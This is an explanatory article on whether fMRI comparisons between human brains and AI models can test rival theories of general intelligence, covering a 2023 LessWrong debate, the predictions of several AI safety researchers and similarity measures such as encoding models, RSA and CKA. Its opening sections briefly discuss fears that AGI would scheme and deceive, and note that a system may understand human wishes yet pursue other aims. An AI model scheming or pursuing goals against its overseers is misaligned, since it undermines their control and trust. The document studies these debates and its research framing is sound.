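# Testing predictions about AI against brain data: what fMRI comparisons of humans and models can show

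## The dispute over general intelligence and the proposal to test it with brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across a living human brain while a person reads, calculates or looks at pictures. For roughly a decade, neuroscientists have compared these recordings with the internal activity of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, to learn whether brains and networks process information in similar ways. This work also matters to people who argue about the future of AI. They disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with the breadth of ability that humans have, and much of that disagreement goes back to an older one about how humans come to have general ability. In 2023, one of them suggested that brain scans might help settle part of the dispute.

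### The exchange of December 2023

The brain-scan proposal came up on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI risk, in the comments on Thane Ruthenis's *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.) Ruthenis was answering more optimistic researchers who had studied large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They argued that nothing in these models or their training suggested hidden scheming, so older fears about AGI seemed exaggerated. Ruthenis accepted their claims about language models but rejected the extension of those claims to AGI.

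Ruthenis wrote that fears about AGI concern systems that model the world, plan within it and act on their plans. Humans and some human groups are the only such systems anyone has observed, and people deceive and plot, more effectively the more intelligent they are. In his view, the fears are therefore extrapolated from humans, and a well-behaved language model is evidence against them only if it belongs to the same class of systems as humans. Ruthenis thought that the models of 2023 did not. He took their lack of scheming as a sign that they lacked general intelligence, while the optimists took it as a sign that general intelligence could be safe.

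Several commenters thought this was too strong. One objected that an analogy needs a shared mechanism, as when an analog computer simulates a spring because roughly similar equations govern both, and that nobody had shown what mechanism future AI would share with people. Another thought the steerability of language models was modest evidence, at odds of 1.5:1 or 2:1, that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goal-seeking. Ruthenis conceded that his title may have been too strong. His narrower claim was that the algorithms current systems run need not include everything involved in an AGI's thinking. He added that both camps relied on about the same evidence, namely a comparison class that might be wrong and an ambitious theory without much rigour.

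One commenter asked Ruthenis what would change his mind. Ruthenis described an AI that could carry a software project through previously unsolved mathematics on its own. The commenter objected that very few people alive could do that unaided, and said there had to be a lower bar. If humans are the proof that general intelligence can exist, the commenter argued, a theory of general intelligence must have consequences for humans, and some of those should show up in everyday thinking. The commenter proposed scanning people with fMRI while they did the tasks Ruthenis had just listed, then applying some similarity metric to the scans. On Ruthenis's view, the scans should look much alike, since people use the same general algorithm for each task. The commenter expected less similarity on the views of Jacob Cannell or Quintin Pope.

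Cannell, who took part in the thread, holds that a simple learning process produces general ability once it has enough scale and enough human culture to learn from. Pope is associated with shard theory, which holds that behaviour comes from many learned heuristics triggered by particular situations. Both sides already knew the idea that a theory of the brain implies predictions about AI. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) had contrasted the view that the brain is a general learner with the view that it is a set of specialised modules shaped by evolution, and claimed that the two lead to very different predictions about the route to AGI and how far AGI will differ from people. But Ruthenis told Cannell that he too thought the brain learns most of its algorithms from scratch. They disagreed about whether one of those is a general-intelligence algorithm, a finer difference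 than the one between a general learner and innate modules, and harder to see in a scan.

Ruthenis guessed that something like the proposal might work, but he was unsure about "the precise operationalization", meaning the choice of tasks, measure and threshold that would turn the idea into an experiment. The proposed tasks were stages of a single technical project: writing code, noticing that a formula does not fit, deriving new theory, and designing a procedure to check it. A person does all of these by reading symbols, holding them in mind and concentrating, so the scans would resemble one another to some degree whichever theory is true. Finding "lots of similarity" therefore could not count against either side unless both had said beforehand how much they expected.

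The commenter had allowed that one metric might not be enough. People who study such measures professionally have similar doubts. *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter on how to tell whether two brains or AI models are alike, says it is too much to ask that a single metric quantify similarity across experiments. But the commenter insisted that, even without a perfect metric, Ruthenis should be able to name *some* difference between what he expected and what his opponents expected.

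He did not name one for the scans. Ruthenis said he would join a written dialogue with Cannell, Pope or Nora Belrose, another of the optimists, if the others were keen, but he expected little from it. Debate had not settled long-standing disagreements of this kind before, and he preferred that each side publish its case in full. He was also tired of arguing about what would count as evidence when people could look for some. Nobody in the exchange picked the tasks or the measure.

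### Other evidence from humans

The scans were one of several appeals to evidence about humans in the thread. Ruthenis also mentioned that people seem able to navigate environments they have no prior experience of, which he thought was hard to reconcile with the basic predictions of shard theory. He admitted that this example is weak because it rests largely on introspection and had not persuaded anyone who was not already inclined to agree. He also pointed to the "magical number" of seven, plus or minus two, the rough limit on how many items a person can hold in short-term memory. He did not spell out the inference, but presumably finding the same limit for digits, words and chess positions would suggest a single mechanism, although many separate circuits could each have their own limit.

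Someone else raised the case of children who had been blind from early life and whose sight doctors later restored. Their case bears on a question philosophers have discussed for centuries, whether a person who knows shapes only by touch would recognise them on first seeing them. Ruthenis doubted that the case was relevant, but he predicted that the children would not understand the new sense at once and would then learn it very fast, from just a few examples. Another participant replied that the learning takes longer, over several nights of sleep, which he compared to large batches of training updates in a neural network. He said the children still learn faster than infants because they already have a working model of the world from their other senses.

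The result did not force either man to change his view, because both expected the children to learn, and to learn faster than a newborn does. They disagreed about how much practice the children would need, but neither had given a figure before hearing the result. If one had predicted "under an hour" and the other "more than a week", observing the same children would have tested their views.

Cannell had claimed that, apart from scale, the human brain has no significant architectural advance over the brains of its primate ancestors. In response, a commenter cited an experiment in which researchers injected human glial progenitor cells (precursors of the brain's non-neuronal support cells) into newborn mice, which later learned some tasks faster than ordinary mice. Cannell said he would not have predicted this. He suspected that the experimenters might have unintentionally picked favourable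 tests, and noted that the change seemed to make the animals use more energy. The experiment is still the clearest evidence in this part of the thread, because it concerns a physical difference between human and mouse brains and its result surprised Cannell. It does not isolate a general algorithm, however, and faster learning from better support cells is compatible with his view that one simple learning process accounts for most of the brain's abilities.

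### Two tests that are easy to confuse

The 2023 proposal, which can be called the *cross-task test*, compares human brain scans with each other, not with an AI model. A person does two different tasks in the scanner, and the researcher measures how similar the two recordings are. The test is meant to show whether people use the same brain mechanisms whenever they think hard, whatever the subject.

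Most later research on brains and AI uses a different test, the *human–model test*. A person in a scanner reads a story or looks at photographs, a model receives the same material, and the researcher measures how well the model's internal activity matches the person's brain activity. The test began with vision. *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) describes two early comparisons, one led by Daniel Yamins using recordings from single cells and one led by Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi using fMRI. Both teams found that networks trained on images represent images in ways similar to the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain regions that recognizes objects. But *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a literature review written with AI safety in mind, mostly lists points on which experts still disagree.

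Researchers often call such a match "representational alignment" or "brain alignment". "Brain similarity" is a plainer name and avoids confusion with alignment in the safety sense, which concerns a model's aims. A model can closely match a visual region without having any aims.

A result on one test doesn't settle the other. If a woman's scans were nearly identical whether she was proving a theorem or planning a journey, that would favour Ruthenis's view of people, but a language model might still prove theorems and plan journeys by quite different means. If a language model's activity matched her brain activity very closely while she read a novel, the match might come entirely from the regions that process words, and she might do her planning elsewhere. Ruthenis argues that general ability in people comes from one algorithm and that language models lack it. The cross-task test bears on the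 first claim. Testing the second requires looking inside a model, and the human–model test is one way to do that.

### What brain recordings contain

An fMRI scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby blood vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons use up. Blood with oxygen and blood without it differ slightly in their magnetic properties, and the scanner detects the difference. The blood response peaks about five or six seconds after the neural activity that causes it and takes several more to fade, while a listener hears two or three words every second. The responses to neighbouring words therefore overlap, and researchers have to separate them statistically.

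The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, commonly two or three millimetres on a side, and takes a reading from each one every second or two. A scan is therefore a list of numbers, and the simplest way to compare two scans is to correlate their lists. The correlation is high when the voxels most active in one task are also the most active in the other. But each voxel holds many thousands of neurons, and two groups of neurons inside it may do different jobs and produce the same reading. Similar scans therefore show that two tasks engage the same places to a similar degree, but they do not show whether the same algorithm runs there, which is what Ruthenis and Cannell disagree about.

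The readings also have no natural zero, so researchers measure activity during a task against another condition, often rest. The choice of condition affects the result. If researchers compare both coding and algebra with rest, the two tasks will share the activity involved in looking at a screen and pressing buttons. Comparing each task with an easy version of itself removes most of that overlap.

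Other instruments measure the timing of brain activity more precisely than fMRI, but its location less precisely. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp measure the voltages that large groups of neurons produce together. EEG can track activity to the millisecond, but the skull blurs the signal, so its source is hard to locate. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of the same electrical currents. The skull distorts these fields much less, so MEG matches the timing of EEG and locates activity better, though still imperfectly.

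Electrodes inside the skull record brain activity with precise timing and location, and sometimes record single neurons. Surgeons implant them for medical reasons, most often to find the source of epileptic seizures, so there are few patients to study and the placement of the electrodes depends on their treatment. fMRI is the natural choice for comparing activity across tasks over the whole brain, but studying how a thought unfolds step by step requires one of the faster methods.

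### What happens inside a language model

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually has thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In the standard design, each layer revises every token's vector by mixing in information from earlier tokens and then transforming the result. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token that might come next. One run through the stack is called a *forward pass*. The model writes a sentence by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again.

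A model's *weights* determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The vectors that pass between layers change with every input. These vectors are the model's "internal activity" and the counterpart to a brain recording. A researcher with access to the model can read them exactly, at every layer and for every word, which no instrument allows for a brain. But companies keep the internals of many of their strongest models private, and outside researchers work mostly with models whose weights are public.

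The stretch of activity that researchers examine also matters. Ruthenis's narrower claim was about the algorithms that models run within forward passes. His critics answered that a model can do much of its reasoning in writing, over many passes, by rereading its own notes. One of them gave a chance of around 15 per cent that AI will automate research and development while still unable to do any non-trivial reasoning about the consequences of its actions within a single pass. In that case, a researcher who looked for planning in a single pass would miss it, because the plan would be spread over pages of text and thousands of passes. A person may take several minutes to work through a hard problem, so researchers comparing that person with a model have to specify which of the model's passes correspond to which of those minutes.

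## Working out what each theory predicts about brains

Researchers need to know what each theory of general intelligence predicts before they choose which minutes of a scan to compare. A theory about how people think doesn't by itself predict blood oxygen levels, so researchers have to add *bridging assumptions* about where in the brain the proposed mechanism operates, when it is active and how much activity it causes. These assumptions can be false even if the theory is true.

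Four views of general intelligence matter most here. The people who hold them have published forecasts about AI but very few predictions about brain scans, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their writing. They might reject some of these inferences.

### One general-purpose algorithm

Ruthenis set out the *single-algorithm view* in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a post published some months before the December exchange. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and he offers two analogies to make this seem less odd. The first is to Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, while systems that fall just short are far more limited. The second is to probability theory, where a few reasonable demands on reasoning under uncertainty leave only one set of rules that meets them. The first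 analogy makes a sharp threshold conceivable and the second suggests there may be only one way to cross it, but neither is evidence that human thought works like this.

The mechanism Ruthenis describes is a component of the mind that quickly works out rules of thumb for unfamiliar situations, without much trial and error. It can also leave tasks to learned habits. He adds that people are "not generally intelligent when they're not concentrating". This is the most useful remark in the post for designing a scan, because it indicates when the component should be active. If the component uses the same brain tissue each time, and enough of it to register in voxels, a woman working on an unfamiliar proof and then on an unfamiliar logistics problem should show a common pattern, which should fade when she does practised versions of both. This prediction is more specific than the 2023 proposal, which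 was only to look for similarity.

Ruthenis thinks language models have a great deal of crystallized intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), and he expects the two to work differently. He gives the example of telling a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 plus vulpnftj. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. He thinks it slots the new name into a ready-made template for equations, and that everything else the models of 2023 did was the same process at higher levels of abstraction. If he is right, a model should match a person's brain activity while the person draws on stored knowledge, and match it poorly while the person works out something new. Making the model larger should not close the gap.

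He predicts that scaling up language models will not produce AGI, and that ability will jump when some other design does. The jump could happen within a few steps of a single training run, because developers would be giving the new component far more computation than it needs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about AGI, defended a related claim in a series of written debates in late 2021, including *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, with the researcher Carl Shulman. According to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who joined that discussion, Yudkowsky believes that a single underlying ability drives a species' impact on the world, and that this ability goes from absent to human level or above with nothing in between. On this view, rats, dogs and chimpanzees lack the ability, and it appeared between chimpanzees and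 humans.

Ajeya Cotra, another participant, instead took Yudkowsky to mean that the important innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and certain birds or primates, and that it allowed those lineages to benefit more from larger brains. A brain study testing Shah's reading should look for something that human brains have and chimpanzee brains lack, whereas on Cotra's reading both may have it and the human brain just has more room to use it.

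### Many circuits from one learning process

Cannell and Pope hold versions of the *learned-circuits view*, which attributes general ability to a simple learning process at scale. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a simple and uniform structure. In the 2023 thread he added that the brain repeats the same components for everything from vision to advanced mathematics, and that these components are much like those of modern artificial networks. He wrote that people outdo other animals because they have larger brains and a language through which they inherit what earlier generations worked out, and that a human raised by animals would be just a smart animal.

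Ruthenis asked what such a brain learns if it does not learn algorithms, and whether people learning to add merely memorise a table of sums. Cannell replied that they largely do. Most people memorise the sums of single digits, then learn a short mental program for adding longer numbers one digit at a time. A few pick up shortcuts or more complicated methods.

His answer shows how a learned-circuits account could apply to a scan. Long addition would use remembered sums and a routine for going through steps in order, and other tasks that need either one would use the same circuits. If the circuits learned from different lessons are far enough apart for voxels to separate them, two scans should look more alike the more skills and materials their tasks share. Scans of two equally difficult but otherwise unrelated tasks should look less alike than scans of an easy and a hard algebra problem.

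Pope's version of shard theory leads to fewer predictions of this kind. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, by one of the theory's proponents, explains how its heuristics form. The brain's networks start out roughly random and improve through many local adjustments. Some of these come from predicting their own inputs, and others from temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate of future reward using the estimate that follows it. But shard theory mainly explains what people come to value, so it gives little guidance about which brain regions should be active while someone solves an equation.

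Cannell's 2023 remarks about GPT-4 are the best starting point for the human–model test. He judged the model at least as capable as the language areas of the human cortex alone, but weak at planning, creativity and controlling a body. He attributed these weaknesses to missing components that brains use for planning and search, and expected developers to add them soon. If similar abilities come from similar circuits, a model from that period should match language regions well and planning regions badly, and the match with planning regions should improve as developers add these components.

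Ruthenis's view predicts nearly the same thing for the models of 2023. The two men disagree about what happens later, so a single measurement of one model would not distinguish their views, but a series of measurements on successively larger or better-equipped models might.

Cannell forecasts that progress towards AGI will follow the growth of computing hardware fairly smoothly, and that the resulting systems will resemble human minds because their developers train them on human thought. He accepts that culture produced one abrupt change in human history, but thinks AI cannot repeat it because AI already learns from accumulated culture.

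Neuron counts, which Shulman cited in his debate with Yudkowsky, give some support to the claim about brain size. In rodents, brain mass grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so larger brains have less densely packed neurons. In primates the power is about 1.1, so neurons stay densely packed even in large brains. The human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as an elephant's, although the elephant's weighs twice as much. Shulman leaned towards explaining human intelligence by brain size, experience and what the animal finds rewarding, but said the evidence did not show this cleanly. The counts also fit Cotra's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view, that some early change allowed primate brains to grow efficiently.

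### A learning design that language models lack

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, agrees with Cannell on many points. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he argues that the cortex and some other regions begin life useless, like an artificial network whose weights are still random, and become useful only through learning. In his view, these regions can start with a complicated layout and a tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, but not with ready-made knowledge. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain specific evolved reflexes.

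Ruthenis, who had read Byrnes's series, agrees with both men that the cortex is mostly a learning system, so evidence for this would not support one of the three over the others.

Byrnes disagrees with Cannell about what kind of learning it is. He holds the *brain-like design view*, that the cortex's learning algorithm is the main source of human intelligence and that language models lack it. He expects language models to fall short of AGI and researchers to find the missing algorithm eventually, perhaps in a small, little-noticed group. Since human brains run on modest resources, the resulting system might run on a single consumer graphics card, and progress after the discovery could be very fast.

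It is hard to derive a prediction about the cross-task test from Byrnes's theory. The same learning algorithm would operate throughout the cortex whether a person was proving theorems or playing tennis, so the theory is compatible with both high and low similarity. The human–model test looks more promising, but only if systems that learn differently also end up with different internal activity. They may not, just as two students can learn French by different methods and finish with much the same French. If a trained language model matched the cortex closely, Byrnes could still argue that the model had needed vastly more text to get there and could not go on to learn a new field unaided.

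People who accept most of Byrnes's neuroscience can also locate the difference between brains and language models outside the cortex. The cortex may do roughly what language models do, building up a predictive picture of the world, while models lack any counterpart to the regions beneath it. A model could then match the cortex very well and still lack something essential, and researchers would have to look for the difference in deep structures such as the basal ganglia, which help to select actions. A finding that models match the cortex would therefore count against Byrnes only if he accepted the assumption about learning and activity.

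### The same world, the same representations

The *shared-representations view* is more about what a system knows than how it thinks. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, has proposed that the world divides naturally into abstractions, such as "tree" or "pressure", which summarise the information that matters at a distance. He also proposes that very different minds will find most of the same abstractions. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* lists similarity between brains and AI models as possible evidence for or against this natural abstractions hypothesis.

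In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related argument that as artificial networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They gave three reasons. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find a good solution if one exists. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the choice. As further support, they cited growing similarity between networks and brains.

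Of the four views, this one leads most directly to the human–model test. If a brain and a model have learned from the same parts of the world, their representations should become more alike as the model improves, whatever its design. The view makes no distinctive prediction about whether two tasks produce similar activity in one person's brain. At most, it predicts that the concept "bridge" should produce a similar pattern whether the person is designing a bridge or reading about one.

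One objection to the hypothesis is that some similarity scores rise with network size for statistical reasons alone. Two networks can also place the same items close together but arrange everything else differently, in which case they share some local structure but not an overall representation of reality. Different kinds of data can also have only so much in common, since no photograph contains everything in a paragraph about tax law.

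A further objection to comparisons with brains is that language models learn from text that people wrote. Cannell describes this training as getting networks to replicate human thoughts, and that alone could make a model resemble a brain, even if the structure of the world played no part. A model trained only on photographs or weather measurements would be a better test, because a match with the brain would be less likely to come from copying people's words.

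The forecast is about how well people will understand AI systems. If models and people share concepts, it may be easier to find human intentions and values inside a model's representation of the world. Shared concepts would tell us little about when AGI will arrive, and they would not make it safe, since a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Ruthenis lists Wentworth among those who share his pessimistic view, and himself argues that the universe "abstracts well". A strong match between brains and language models would support Wentworth's hypothesis without counting against Ruthenis's view.

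### The predictions side by side

In the table, "stated" marks claims that a view's holders made themselves and "inferred" marks reconstructions.

| View | Claim about mechanism | Bridging assumption | Cross-task test | Human–model test | AI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-algorithm (Ruthenis; Yudkowsky's is related) | One procedure handles unfamiliar problems | It uses the same tissue each time, and enough to show in voxels | Unfamiliar tasks share a pattern that practised ones lack (inferred) | Good match for stored knowledge, poor match for new reasoning at any scale (inferred) | Language models do not scale to AGI; a sudden jump comes with another design (stated by Ruthenis) |
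| Learned-circuits (Cannell, Pope) | A simple learning process builds each skill from experience | Different lessons leave circuits far enough apart to tell | Similarity follows shared skills and materials (inferred) | Good match for language; the match for planning improves as developers add components (inferred from Cannell's remarks) | Fairly smooth progress towards human-like AI (stated by Cannell) |
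| Brain-like design (Byrnes) | The cortex learns by an algorithm that language models lack | Different ways of learning leave different activity | No clear prediction | The match stops improving at some point (inferred) | Language models stop short of AGI; a new design may arrive suddenly (stated) |
| Shared-representations (Wentworth; Huh and colleagues) | Capable learners converge on the same concepts | Brain and model have learned from the same parts of the world | No clear prediction about tasks | The match grows with capability, whatever the design (follows directly from the stated hypothesis) | Human concepts will be easier to find inside AI (inferred) |

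The cross-task column separates only the first two views. The predictions in the last two rows of the human–model column differ mainly in what happens as models improve, so testing them requires several models of different capability.

### Where the derivations fail

The easiest step to doubt is the one from a single algorithm to a single place in the brain. A computer can run the same program on any of its processors. Brains are less flexible, but Ruthenis thinks people learn their general-purpose algorithm, and learning could spread it over many regions or put it in different regions in different people. Its contribution might also be small. Discussing how a weak AGI might first appear, he says the general component's contribution could be "a rounding error" next to that of the system's specialised heuristics. If human brains are similar, a scan could miss the component, and low similarity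 between tasks would not refute him.

High similarity would not refute Cannell either. His essay cites evidence that the basal ganglia act as a kind of central processor that learns to control the cortex. Such a controller would be active in every demanding task, as might the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that respond to many kinds of difficulty. Ruthenis also describes a controller that decides when to rely on habit, and the two might look the same in a scan. The theories differ in whether the controller works out new methods or chooses among old ones, so telling them apart requires problems that no old method can solve.

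Such problems are hard to identify. Ruthenis points out that a game new to a language model may be so close to two familiar ones that a mixture of the old strategies wins it, and that nobody has a map showing which problems are close to which. The same difficulty arises with people, since a mathematician who solves an unfamiliar problem may be reusing a trick from another field without noticing. How hard someone concentrates doesn't show whether they are reusing a known method, because people also concentrate hard on sudoku puzzles whose methods they know by heart.

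Identical algorithms can also produce different scans. The same program may sort a list of names and a list of prices, but the contents of the computer's memory will differ. Voxels likewise respond to what people are thinking about as well as to how they are thinking. Someone might use the same procedure to plan a journey and to prove a theorem, but picture stations and streets during one and symbols during the other. The two whole-brain scans could then show little similarity when correlated. Cannell and Byrnes offer an extreme case, since they believe that one learning algorithm operates in parts of the cortex that do entirely different jobs.

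Even a clear result about people from the cross-task test would not be enough to forecast AI, because the test does not address whether AI has already made the corresponding advance. Under Ruthenis's post, a commenter pointed out that extremely simple systems can be Turing-complete. If general intelligence has a threshold too, it may be equally low, and the commenter asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if the neural networks of about 1995 had already crossed it. Cotra raised a similar question with Yudkowsky. If evolution's important innovation came long before humans, AI's counterpart could be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them.

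A little arithmetic shows how much a doubtful bridging assumption costs. Let T be a theory, B its bridging assumption and R a result. The probability of the result if the theory is true is

P(R | T) = P(R | T and B) × P(B | T) + P(R | T and not B) × P(not B | T).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that high similarity between tasks has a 90 per cent chance if the single-algorithm view and its bridging assumption are both true, and a 50 per cent chance if the view is true but the assumption is false. The chance is also 50 per cent if the rival view is true. If the assumption were certain, high similarity would favour the single-algorithm view by 1.8 to 1. If the assumption is only 40 per cent likely, the chance of high similarity on that view, P(R | T), falls to 0.66, and the result favours the view by about 1.3 to 1. Doubt about the assumption weakens the evidence from low similarity more sharply,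 from 5 to 1 against the view to about 1.5 to 1, because the view's defenders can reasonably blame the assumption.

### Whether the theories must predict anything before AGI

Scans of people would matter less if the theories made clearly different predictions about existing AI systems. In the 2021 debates, Shah doubted that they did. He compared Yudkowsky's position with that of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. Shah thought both were willing to start from existing trends and accepted that a trend can break when whatever drives it changes. They disagreed about whether there is one underlying ability that appears all at once. Christiano thought there were only increasingly general heuristics, or that any such threshold lay well below human level. If this summary was accurate, Shah told them, "you agree on basically everything" until the transition Yudkowsky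 expected, so no bet between them could be settled before it was too late to matter.

Yudkowsky's own comments partly support this. He told Shulman that his worldview "permits but does not mandate" both strange and powerful AI in the last years before AGI and an AI at the level of a chimpanzee. A view that permits so many outcomes is hard to prove wrong. In another of the debates, Ngo and Yudkowsky, he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were some evidence for the rival outlook. He later told Cotra that his opponents' views had predicted GPT-3's success more narrowly than his own had, though he thought a disappointing next model would count against those views more than GPT-3 had counted for them.

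Shah may still have overstated the agreement. Shulman said that sudden large improvements in programming or competition mathematics would favor Yudkowsky's view if they came from one local discovery, without a matching increase in computation. Yudkowsky agreed that such improvements were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. A reader of the published debate argued that Yudkowsky's view does make weaker predictions about earlier events, because he expects a jump at AGI partly due to a general belief that technology advances in jumps, and those should be visible sooner. But someone could give up that general belief and keep the claim about AGI, so a decade of smooth progress would be stronger evidence against the larger worldview than against the theory of intelligence.

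In Shah and Yudkowsky, the record of a later debate, Ngo gives a different reason for asking Yudkowsky for advance predictions. He asks for them, much as one might ask a person to bet, to tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky objects that this is the wrong test for some ideas. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody expects probability theory to lead to a discovery like that. He says it is better to ask how we know that some real thing comes close to the abstraction. Yudkowsky is right that a piece of mathematics need not lead to discoveries. But his question also applies to human brains, and answering it means finding out whether people think the way the abstraction describes.

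The scan proposal rests on the argument that a theory drawn from people should make predictions about people. That argument also limits how far Shah's remark applies, because the remark concerned AI systems that had not yet reached the disputed transition. If the transition exists, adult humans have already passed it, so whatever Yudkowsky and Ruthenis think changes at that point has already changed in every volunteer who could be scanned.

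Ruthenis has said what he would expect if he were wrong, though his answer was about animals. When the commenter under his 2023 post asked what the world would look like without a threshold, he replied that animals' mental abilities would vary much more, that people would generalise less well, and that the world would make less sense to us. For example, we would see octopuses do things that reliably benefited them but be unable to work out why. Since people seem able to understand any animal's plans, he counts this as evidence for his view. This is a real consequence of the theory, but he drew it from facts that everyone already knew, and we can't easily tell how many octopus plans we have failed to notice.

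The human evidence he relies on most is also about behaviour. He thinks a single variable accounts for much of a person's competence in every field, and that someone with an IQ of 140 would far outperform someone with an IQ of 90 at almost any mental task. His theory therefore has to fit how well people perform across tasks. It does not have to fit any particular scan unless he also accepts an assumption linking the theory to brain activity, for instance that the component is active in the same regions of a person's brain whenever that person meets something unfamiliar. If he rejected all such assumptions, the degree of similarity between scans would not be evidence for or against his view.

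## Scoring how similar a model is to a brain

Most predictions about the human–model test concern how well a model matches the brain, or whether the match improves from one model to the next. Testing them requires a score for the match. Researchers calculate this score in several ways, and the results can conflict for the same model and brain.

The most common scoring method is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the AI model's internal activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and found that 22 used it.

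### From a story to a score

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used the method with an unusually large amount of data per person. Three people each listened to about 95 podcast stories over 20 scanning sessions, with no task except to pay attention. The scanner took a reading every two seconds, giving about 33,000 readings per voxel.

The researchers fed the transcripts to language models with public weights and recorded the vector each layer produced for each word. They let the context before each word grow to 512 tokens, cut it to 256 and let it grow again. They then interpolated between the words' vectors to get one vector for each scanner reading.

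To allow for the lag in the blood response, the researchers matched each reading with the vectors from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier, joined into one long list:

x(t) = [h(t − 2), h(t − 4), h(t − 6), h(t − 8)]

Here h(t) is the layer's vector at time t, in seconds. Using four delays lets the regression estimate the shape of each voxel's blood response, so nobody has to assume it in advance. The predicted reading for voxel v is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list:

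ŷ_v(t) = w_v · x(t)

The list is very long. In the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, one of the model families in the study, each layer's vector has 7,168 entries. Four delays make that 28,672, so the regression must estimate 28,672 weights from 33,000 readings. An ordinary regression would fit the noise along with the signal. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights. It picks the w_v that minimises

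Σ_t (y_v(t) − w_v · x(t))² + λ‖w_v‖²

where y_v(t) is the actual reading, ‖w_v‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on part of the training data. The penalty has limits. In the widest models the weights outnumber the readings, and Antonello and colleagues suspect that this is why the scores of their largest models levelled off.

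The last step uses stories that played no part in the fitting. Each person heard two test stories five times and a third ten times, and the researchers averaged the repetitions to reduce noise. A voxel's score is the correlation, over the course of the test story, between the predicted and the recorded activity:

r_v = corr(ŷ_v, y_v)

The best-predicted voxels in one person reached 0.82. Averaging over the whole cortex and all three people gives one score per model.

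This score leaves out any model activity that doesn't help predict brain activity. It also depends heavily on how much brain data went into the fitting. When Antonello and colleagues used ten times as many training stories, the score of the same language model more than doubled. Raw scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies had similar amounts of data.

Most studies keep the mapping from model to brain linear, because a more flexible mapping could itself learn some of what is needed to predict brain activity. The system in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible mapping. It combines the activity of a text model, an audio model and a video model, and passes it through a further network trained on brain recordings. It won a 2025 competition to predict the brain activity of people watching videos, ahead of more than 260 other teams. Without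 its main trained component, its score fell from 0.31 to 0.23. This design is good for predicting brain activity, but if it were used to measure how brain-like a language model is, it would credit the model with what the extra network learned from brain recordings.

### Comparing how stimuli are arranged

Other measures involve no fitting. They compare which stimuli each system treats as alike.

For *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a researcher presents the same set of stimuli, such as 100 sentences, to a person and a model. For every pair of sentences, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns of brain activity are, often as one minus their correlation. This produces a table of 4,950 differences for the brain. The researcher makes the same table for the model and correlates the two:

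RSA = corr(differences in the brain, differences in the model)

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't require matching voxels to model units, and it can compare systems of different sizes. However, it doesn't show where in a brain region the information is, and it weights irrelevant units the same as relevant ones. It works best when stimuli are presented separately, because responses to neighbouring words in a story overlap.

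*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) follows a similar idea. Let Y be a table of brain responses with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel, and let X be the same kind of table for the model's units. After subtracting each column's average, which is the "centring", the simplest version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top line adds up the squared covariances between every unit and every voxel. The bottom line scales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a system compared with itself. Because CKA squares the covariances, the patterns that vary most dominate the score, and a feature that matters but varies little hardly counts. With few stimuli and many units, the score can also be high by chance.

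*Nearest-neighbour measures* look only at the closest items. For each stimulus, a researcher lists the k stimuli nearest to it in the brain and the k nearest in the model, then calculates the average overlap:

overlap = average over stimuli of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "violin" are "cello", "flute" and "guitar" in the brain, and "cello", "guitar" and "hammer" in the model. Two of the three match, so the overlap for "violin" is two thirds. If k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of stimuli, unrelated systems would overlap by k/(n − 1) on average. With ten neighbours among 1,001 stimuli, the chance level is therefore 1 per cent. Neighbour-overlap measures ignore the order of the neighbours and the distances to all other stimuli.

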